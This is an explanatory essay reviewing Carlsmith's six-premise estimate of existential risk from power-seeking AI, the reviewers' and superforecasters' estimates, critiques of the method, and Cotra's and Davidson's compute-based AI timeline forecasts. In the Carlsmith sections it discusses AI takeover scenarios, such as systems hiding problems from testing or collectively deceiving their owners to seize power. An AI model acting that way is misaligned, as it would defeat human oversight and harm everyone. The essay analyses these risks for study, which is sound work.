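In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the argument that AI systems might take power from humans because power would help them achieve almost any objective. He focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. These are the "advanced planning systems" in the table.

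Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building advanced planning systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
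| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This scales up until humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases the 65% for the first premise on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by other work at the foundation and by expert opinion. He doesn't defend that figure in the report. He gives the second premise 80% because planning seems useful for many jobs that people want AI to do. The other 20% is mostly for worlds in which collections of narrower systems do those jobs.

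For the third premise, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to make a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, because developers train systems by selecting for good behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, where people can monitor it and limit what it can do. Testing should reveal many problems in advance unless the system hides them, and companies have commercial and legal reasons not to release something dangerous. He settled on a probability of 40% for this premise.

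Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to give people some warning before the damage reaches $1 trillion. He still gives the fourth premise 65%, because many companies and governments could deploy such systems and some would be reckless. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humanity losing control of its future. Governments might recall products or agree on bans after a disaster of that size, so he gives the fifth premise only 40%. He admits he hadn't thought much about the sixth.

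He would add a percentage point or two to the 5% for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. By May 2022 he had raised it to above 10%, close to the top of that range. In his note announcing the change, he doesn't say which premises had become more likely or what had persuaded him, so readers can't tell whether he had new evidence or weighed the old arguments differently.

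Carlsmith thanks 22 people for input at earlier stages, most of them colleagues or people who work on AI safety. He warns that the people he talks to most about the subject are "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it, and that he is too. In the post announcing the draft, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he presents the numbers as his personal, unstable views, not those of Open Philanthropy. The foundation later said that it had no institutional view on AI, though people have disputed whether the 5% guided its grants.

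Carlsmith hoped that separate premises would let people see where they disagreed with him. At least one later project used them this way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims about capable, misaligned and power-seeking systems to his premises, but notes that the two sets are not identical.

### The commissioned reviews

Open Philanthropy solicited reviews of the draft using a form titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*. It asked reviewers for probabilities because it considered even rough ones more useful than words like "plausible". Aschenbrenner's completed copy dates from 10 August 2021. In the form's instructions, Open Philanthropy told reviewers that Carlsmith would see their answers by default, but that they could privately send the foundation anything they wanted to keep from him.

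Twelve reviewers agreed to have their reviews published, two of them anonymously. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* also mentions an academic economist who declined. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are academic philosophers, and Wallace had also advised Carlsmith on the brain report. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares work on AI safety or forecasting, and Ben Garfinkel studies AI governance. The anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

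| Reviewer | Advanced systems feasible (premise 1) | Safe ones much harder to build (premise 3) | Humans lose power (premise 5) | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 95%* | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
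| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Computer scientist | over 99% | – | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

*Soares gave this figure for a similar premise that assumed only premise 1.

The median of the twelve reviewers' estimates is just under 3%, close to Carlsmith's 5%, but the individual answers differ so much that the median is not very reassuring. Soares's figure is more than three million times Thorstad's. Similar totals can also come from opposite views. Wallace and the software engineer both gave 2%, but Wallace thought the technology was unlikely to exist by 2070. The engineer was almost sure that it would, but gave only a 10% chance to the trillion-dollar failures in premise 4.

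Some objections concerned the technology. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, and wanted more discussion of what would happen if developers built AI from separate modules. Wallace suspected that anyone who understood how to build such systems would also have learned much about how to set their goals. Others disagreed with Carlsmith about how society would respond. Aschenbrenner expected people to correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, with help from other AI systems, unless progress was extremely fast or many systems worked together to deceive their owners. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called the report clear and well reasoned, but expected governments and companies to respond so badly that they would fail to solve even a moderately difficult technical problem.

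These reviewers had no measurement they could cite to correct Carlsmith's probability that a trillion-dollar disaster would lead to effective regulation, whereas an expert on neurons could cite one to correct his firing rate. Not all of them were new to the project, since Garfinkel and Soares had commented on earlier stages of it.

### The superforecasters

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started a project to have superforecasters assess Carlsmith's premises. Superforecasters are people with top records in forecasting tournaments, usually without special training in the subject they forecast. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding under a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment.

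The superforecasters, some of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, read the report and first worked alone on nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where more superforecasters joined in and they could challenge each other and change their answers. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

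| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced planning systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

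The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technology but much less worried about its consequences. Their first three medians multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But they thought people would likely prevent a very costly failure, and would very likely recover if one happened. In separate questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from AI out of human control.

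Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on short-term questions when forecasting 2070. He also already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He saw little reason to defer to them on the sixth premise, because whether it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to take power permanently from humans is largely an ethical question. He conceded that the result made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, reasoning that he had to become less confident after seeing lower numbers because higher ones would have made him more confident.

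Later evidence supports some of his caution about their record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a separate tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. But the experts did better on three tests of language models. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to the score that models achieved in mathematics, 7.2% in general knowledge and 20.1% in reading comprehension. The experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

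This is a reason to distrust superforecasters on the pace of AI progress, but it doesn't explain why they put the overall risk lower than Carlsmith did. Their median for premise 1 was higher than his. The gap comes from different estimates of whether people would prevent or contain a disaster and how bad the result would be, and test scores are hardly evidence about either.

### The multiple stage fallacy

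Soares and Kokotajlo both objected to the method itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, uses the name "multiple stage fallacy" for the mistake of making an event look improbable by dividing it into many steps. Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. But people may find it hard to imagine a world where those steps have happened, or may be reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. There may also be routes to the outcome that skip some of the steps.

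To estimate the probability of premise 5, one of the premises to which Carlsmith gave 40%, readers have to imagine a world where safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, companies have deployed unsafe ones anyway, the damage has passed $1 trillion, and earlier warnings have failed to prevent this. If they still assume humanity is as competent as they thought at the start when they estimate its chances of recovery, their probability for premise 5 will be too low.

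Changing two numbers shows how much this could matter. Lifland gave 75% to premise 3 and 80% to premise 5. With those figures, and Carlsmith's for the rest, the calculation becomes:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.19

The risk rises from 5% to 19%. Garfinkel's 15% and 30% for the same two premises lower it to 1.4%. Smaller errors add up too. Raising the first five probabilities to 72%, 89%, 44%, 72% and 44% gives 8.5%, though none rises by more than nine percentage points. Lowering them by the same amounts gives about 3%. A long chain of premises therefore magnifies errors in both directions, and the answer is too low only if people tend to underestimate the probabilities of the individual premises.

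Kokotajlo's figures look like an example of that tendency. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Part of the difference could be catastrophes that don't need all six premises. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%. That gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters give two premises probabilities of 90% and 30%, 30% and 90%, and 30% and 30%. The median for each premise is 30%, so the medians multiply to 9%. But the forecasters' own products are 27%, 27% and 9%, with a median of 27%.

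Lifland and Soares also thought that Carlsmith had framed the question the wrong way round. He asks what must go wrong for humanity to lose control, which makes catastrophe seem to require a lot of bad luck. One could instead ask what must go right for catastrophe to become very unlikely. Survival then has many conditions, since developers might have to solve the technical problem, persuade every important competitor to use the solution, and keep doing so as systems improve.

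Carlsmith anticipated much of this and accepts part of it. He agrees that his figure is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. But he replies that some events do require many things to happen, that a shorter argument can hide necessary conditions, and that a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He also tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this does little to remove the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. A stronger test would give the short version to people who had never seen the long one.

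### Thorstad's case that the estimate is too high

Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% is about one in five million. Nearly all the difference from Carlsmith's estimate comes from premise 3, where Thorstad's figure is 400 times lower, and premise 5, where it is 80 times lower. He doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. He also wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power because power helps achieve most goals.

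Other researchers have tried to prove mathematical versions of that claim. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems and applies them mainly to two models, one of which Soares helped to develop. Even if all five succeed, they don't refute Carlsmith directly, because he tried to avoid relying on formal models of agents that maximise a utility function. But they would leave him with an informal argument, and he would have to explain why a particular system, trained in a particular way and under human supervision, would act on the general fact that power is useful.

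Carlsmith shares some of this doubt, which is why he gave premise 3 only a 40% chance of being true. But Thorstad's answer of 0.1% means being 99.9% sure that the premise is false, and pointing out that the argument for danger is incomplete doesn't justify that much confidence. Thorstad would also need either evidence that safe systems will be about as easy to build as unsafe ones, or a reason to treat detailed stories about the distant future as very improbable from the start. Carlsmith has some sympathy for the second idea. He says that his scenario seems like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

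Thorstad's estimate is also highly sensitive to those two premises. If he raised both to 10% and changed nothing else, it would rise about 2,000-fold, to 0.04%, which is still less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's.

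## Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI from biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimate of the brain's computing power in a larger forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer could afford the computation to train a transformative AI model. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gives her 2020 results as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

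The forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, predicted the huge growth in spending on AI. Its median now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because of one input that Cotra had hardly researched.

### How the forecast works

Cotra needed a definition of transformative AI that she could connect to a particular machine. In a 2021 interview, she told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that she meant AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She pictured a single trained model, with many copies working throughout the economy.

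The forecast combines four estimates:

- the computation needed to train such a model with the methods of 2020
- algorithmic progress, which reduces that amount over time
- the price of computation
- the most that a developer would spend on one training run

Dividing the spending by the price gives the number of FLOP a developer can buy in a given year. Multiplying this by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute, measured by how many FLOP would have done the same job in 2020. If a developer can buy 10^30 FLOP in some future year, and algorithms have become 100 times more efficient, the effective compute is 10^32 FLOP. If there is a 30% chance that a transformative model needs 10^32 FLOP or less, the forecast for that year is 30%.

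Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP, more than any other training run of 2019. It cost around $1 million, which is 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's median requirement was 10^35 FLOP, about a trillion times as much computation. At 2020 prices, this would have cost 10^18 dollars, more than 10,000 times what the world economy produces in a year.

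Cotra used the date when training becomes affordable as a proxy for the date when transformative AI arrives. Developers might build it sooner by a cheaper route, such as combining many specialised systems, or later if they can afford the computation but lack suitable data or training environments.

### Training a network the size of a brain

In the 1990s, writers such as Ray Kurzweil predicted that human-level AI would arrive around the time a computer as powerful as a brain cost $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra thought they had left out most of the cost, which comes from finding the right program to run on that computer. In machine learning, this means training.

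She started with the size of the model. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s. A transformative model might need ten times less, since it wouldn't have to do everything a person does. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's, as cameras are bulkier than eyes and take more energy to make. Cotra allowed a factor of about 100 for this and arrived at a model ten times larger than the brain, at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person takes in during one second, such as three or four words of text.

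Next she needed the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a network learns in training. Judging from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she chose about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. A network with more parameters needs more training examples, and each example may involve anything from a fraction of a second to years of experience. Her formula is:

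training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, H is the number of subjective seconds in each example, and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how the number of examples grows with network size, and Cotra estimated them from existing systems. With α at about 0.8, a network ten times larger needs about six times as many examples.

H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, was her biggest source of uncertainty. It is roughly how much experience the model must go through before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a research project might get useful feedback only after months.

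The effect of H is easiest to see with one example per parameter, a simplification that Cotra uses in one of her own rough calculations:

| Length of each example | Calculation | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 10^16 × 1 × 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^30 |
| One hour | 10^16 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 | 10^34 |
| One year | 10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 3 × 10^14 | 10^38 |

Cotra's median estimates range from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones. She expected short-horizon training to be enough for a good deal of valuable work, including customer service, routine programming and help with research. But transformative AI might need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Natural selection acted on that ability over whole lifetimes, so developers might need to test it over months or years.

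### The other anchors

Short, medium and long horizons give three of Cotra's six anchors. The other three take a different quantity from biology as their starting point.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to 10^24 FLOP. This was only ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar. She raised the estimate a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because AI systems learn much more slowly than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

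For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the large model and the long examples but assumed that the model had only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, which greatly reduces the number of examples needed. She doubted that researchers could design anything so compact, and she tested the assumption on mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If the assumption were right, a model with about a tenth of a mouse's brainpower could learn to pick up new video games for around $2.25 million. People had tried and failed to build systems that learn like this, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

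The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might perform 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. She spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

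Before weighting the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability of very low compute requirements. She reasoned that if $1 million or $100 million of computation were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already, or would at least be making a lot more money from AI. She ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and partly discounted those up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

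| Anchor | Rough training requirement in 2020, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Below the medium horizon | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

(The medium-horizon figure is the one-hour example from the previous table.)

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She was about 90% confident that the total computation performed over the course of evolution, or less, would be enough to train transformative AI. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar had learned a complicated game with less computation than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in a single second. She thought a reasonable person might say 75%, but couldn't see how to defend 50%. For the remaining 10%, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

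The resulting distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Its median falls within the medium-horizon anchor, because the three anchors that require less compute have a combined weight of only 35%.

### How Cotra made the report

Cotra has a degree in electrical engineering and computer science, so machine learning was closer to her training than neuroscience was to Carlsmith's, though the evolutionary biology and economics were further from it. The project grew out of discussions with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but she warns that the report doesn't represent either man's views. Christiano also supplied some evidence, including a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts.

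Cotra did most of the work between May 2019, shortly after the release of GPT-2, and July 2020, shortly after the release of GPT-3. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. His main criticism, in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, concerned its "ecumenical" approach. Cotra later put his review in a public folder with other reviews.

Cotra released the report as a draft on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. Epoch AI puts its length at over 200 pages, including appendices. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to share the report's key graphs on Facebook or Twitter, because it might contain errors and did not give the foundation's official view. She also published the code and a spreadsheet so that readers could replace her numbers with their own.

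Cotra discussed the challenges of big research reports, among other things, in the 2021 podcast *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* from 80,000 Hours. She also talks about handling the pressure of high-stakes research in its later collection *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good*.

She split the report into four documents. The first three deal mainly with how much computation it would have taken to train transformative AI in 2020. The fourth covers algorithmic progress, prices, spending and objections to the approach.

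### The input that went wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander, who had reviewed the forecast when it was new, returned to it in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He quotes Cotra's warning that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any of her other three main inputs.

Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), most of which was not about machine learning. She did not examine it in detail, but Christiano, who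 knew the study, told her it suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than these studies suggested. Researchers can work directly on a benchmark such as image classification, but nobody could measure progress on a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would prefer to assume faster progress than the studies suggested.

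Those readers would have been right. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones, where much room for improvement remains. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019.

His comparison uses figures from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. The first column gives the growth that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who later extended her model, had expected. The other two numbers in that column imply the 2.8.

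| Growth per year | Expected | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The time needed to cross twelve orders of magnitude is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth:

- At 3.6 times a year: 12 ÷ 0.556 = about 22 years
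- At 10.7 times a year: 12 ÷ 1.029 = about 12 years

Counting from 2020, the gap closes in 2042 at the first rate and in 2032 at the second. Most of the difference comes from algorithmic progress. Correcting only Cotra's estimate of that progress reduces the time needed to 13 years, while correcting only her estimate of growth in physical computation reduces it to 18.

These dates are simplified, and 2042 is earlier than Cotra's actual median. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2050 requires average growth of only 2.5 times a year, so she must have expected growth to slow. Spending, for example, cannot keep multiplying indefinitely, so the measured rate may fall too.

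The calculation also shows why the strange-looking anchors mattered less than the space they take up in the report suggests. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, an error of one order of magnitude in the training requirement changes the date by 1.8 years. Even an error of a factor of 1,000 would have moved Cotra's forecast by only about five years, while her error in the growth rate moved it by ten. Alexander adds that her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the forecast.

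### Newer measurements

Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year is now at the low end. Epoch AI repeats it in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* and attributes the gain to new training techniques and better data. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, with physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow almost 22-fold a year and rise by twelve orders of magnitude in nine years.

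Some estimates are higher, but they measure how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing AI capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a median estimate of 16 times a year. For the following year, the author expects about 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A developer that copies last year's best model can use everything its rivals have learned since, so this rate need not apply to models that do something new. The interval is also wide enough to include Epoch AI's figure.

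Estimates differ on whether algorithms or physical computation contributed more to the growth. Epoch AI's figures put physical computation slightly ahead, at 3.6 times a year against 3.0 for algorithms. Ho and colleagues' estimate of about six times a year for algorithms would put them well ahead.

Multiplying the two kinds of progress together also makes them look more independent than they are. Researchers need computation to test new ideas, so a developer with more of it can find better algorithms too.

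For a rough comparison with Cotra's anchors, suppose that a leading model of 2026 takes 10^26 FLOP to train. Over six years, algorithms become about 730 times more efficient if they improve threefold each year, and about 47,000 times if they improve sixfold. Training the same model with 2020's algorithms would therefore have taken 7 × 10^28 FLOP by the first estimate, or 5 × 10^30 by the second. Both are well above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^27, yet the economy isn't doubling every two and a half years. The second is close to the short-horizon anchor's 10^31.

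Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because when he wrote, AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds and was getting close to tasks that take a day. But he is measuring the length of the tasks a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples needed in training. She gave the short horizon 20% partly because skills learned from quick feedback might carry over to longer work. Language models learned much of what they know by predicting the next word, and some now finish software tasks that would take a person more than a day. This seems to support the short-horizon anchor, although companies also train their models on longer tasks.

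### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's model does not include AI speeding up AI research. Davidson added this in 2023 and described the main lessons in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He kept her idea that enough effective compute will produce a sufficiently capable model, but replaced the single threshold with a gradual progression, in which AI can at first do a small share of the world's cognitive tasks and eventually all of them.

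In Davidson's central case, training an AI that can do every task takes 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and training one that can do 20% of tasks takes 10,000 times less. AI that can do some research tasks adds to the effort to improve chips and software. Each doubling of software effort produces 1.25 doublings in efficiency, so the next model arrives sooner and can do more of the research. Investors also put in far more money once they see what AI might earn. As a result, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Clearly superhuman AI follows within another year.

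Alexander gives Cotra's date as 2053 and Davidson's as 2043. By 2026, Davidson's date still looked late because he had also assumed slow algorithmic progress.

In 2025 John Crox reran the model with newer evidence, and Alexander draws on this comparison. Crox's figures differ slightly from Alexander's. He says effective compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year in Davidson's original settings and about 12 a year in Epoch AI's data. His starting point, full automation of the economy around 2040, is also slightly earlier than Alexander's.

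| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in computation and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP because of what AI could already do. He judged that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's curve to calculate how much more computation automating the rest would take. After allowing for limits on spending and trying more cautious and more aggressive assumptions, he arrived at an average date of 2030.

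Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers alone. According to Crox, those numbers bring the date forward by only five or six years, and the rest of the shift depends on his own estimate of 2.5%. He admits that this estimate is hard to support with data, and he considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. Measured growth therefore explains much of the error in the older forecasts but doesn't by itself produce a 2030 date.

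Later forecasters have kept much of Cotra's framework. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE, another model of AI and the economy, used her method to set the training requirement.

### The critics

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist came close to finding the error in advance. His main complaint was that the forecast merely restated an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. If chips keep getting cheaper for enough decades, even a simulation of evolution becomes affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that Cotra's was still useful because it turned this assumption into dates. Moore's law has not been the deciding factor so far. But nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress rested on a single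 paper about image classifiers, which he considered a further reason to trust her results less.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the most useful technical criticism. He had two more years of data than Cotra, and correctly guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than she assumed. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used fixed values for algorithmic progress and the rate at which computation gets cheaper, although it spread the training requirement over 22 orders of magnitude.

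If Cotra had given a one-in-five chance to threefold algorithmic progress, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 13 years instead of 22 in that fifth of cases, and much more of her probability would have fallen in the early 2030s. She might also have researched the growth rate more carefully. She published conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast, but she still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander considered current in 2026.

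Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He thought the computation used by brains or by evolution was a poor guide to when people will build AI, because they will build it in some other way. He mocked the forecast for putting transformative AI exactly 30 years away, citing Platt's law, a half-joking rule that AI forecasts always do this. He also suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design would stop bringing much improvement at around the level one might expect of GPT-4.

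That suspicion was wrong. Models descended from GPT-3 have improved far beyond GPT-4, and the relationship between effective compute and performance has mostly held. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. He had argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first, so transformative AI would come before Cotra's median whether deep learning worked quickly or slowly. Deep learning worked quickly, so researchers haven't needed the new paradigm he expected.

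The main reply came from Cotra's manager, Karnofsky. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he had called the forecast the one he found most informative. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still thought the method useful. He argued that by the time anyone can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, someone will probably have built transformative AI, either that way or more cheaply, so the forecast is a rough upper limit on the date. He also disputed that the forecast fit Platt's law, since his own median was 40 years away and some people who used the report had medians of 15 years or less.

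The forecast has held up well as an upper limit. But Cotra had considered reading it that way and decided that her numbers were best treated as a rough central estimate, because other possible errors pushed in the opposite direction. Karnofsky's defence therefore supports her method more than it supports her median estimate.

A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted some other number until the date sounded reasonable. The commenter pointed out that she and Carlsmith had both later moved in the same direction as opinion around them. In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate earlier, to 2040, and said the change came largely from more thought and conversation, not from events.

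Alexander replied that she had little choice of number because only one usable study existed. The arithmetic partly supports him. If she had used the 16-month halving time unchanged, twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years. Even 13 months, the fastest rate in the evidence she cites, would have given 17 years, compared with 12 at Epoch AI's rates. Assuming slower progress therefore made her error worse but did not cause most of it. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision listed about five changes, none of them simply faster algorithmic progress, so she must have had other ways to reach an earlier date. Neither argument can show what she would have done with better data. She later told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every kind of remote computer work in the early 2030s.

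After the retrospective, David Schneider-Joseph raised a further objection in a comment featured in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated how much less efficient than a brain the AI of 2020 would be by comparing human technology with its natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. But most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the AI of 2020, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

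Cotra's forecast depends on its starting year, because algorithmic progress reduces the training requirement from then on. If she had used the same comparisons to set the requirement in 2000, twenty years of progress would already have reduced it by 2020. At her rate of 1.3 times a year, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of about 190, which changes the forecast date by only four years. At three times a year, it would have fallen by a factor of 3.5 billion, which is most of the twelve orders of magnitude she thought remained.

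## David Roodman and Tom Davidson on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth

Cotra assumed in her forecast that AI could make the economy grow about ten times faster. Economists generally expect growth to continue at its present pace or slow down. If they had good reason to rule out growth of 20–30% a year, Open Philanthropy would have had to discard her predicted dates, no matter how carefully she had estimated the cost of training.

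Two of her colleagues, David Roodman and Tom Davidson, looked into whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. Roodman has a mathematics degree and had spent twenty years at two policy research organisations, according to Coefficient Giving's *David Roodman*. Davidson had studied physics and philosophy. Unlike AI takeover, which no discipline studies, economic growth has its own theories, data and specialists, so other people were well placed to point out any mistakes.

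### Roodman's model of the past 12,000 years

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The earliest estimate, $1.6 billion, is a population of about 4 million multiplied by $400 a year, the value economists put on subsistence living in 1990 prices. By 2019, world output had reached $74 trillion. The first doublings probably took thousands of years, and the latest took 19 years.

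Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, the model is one equation for output, Y:

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

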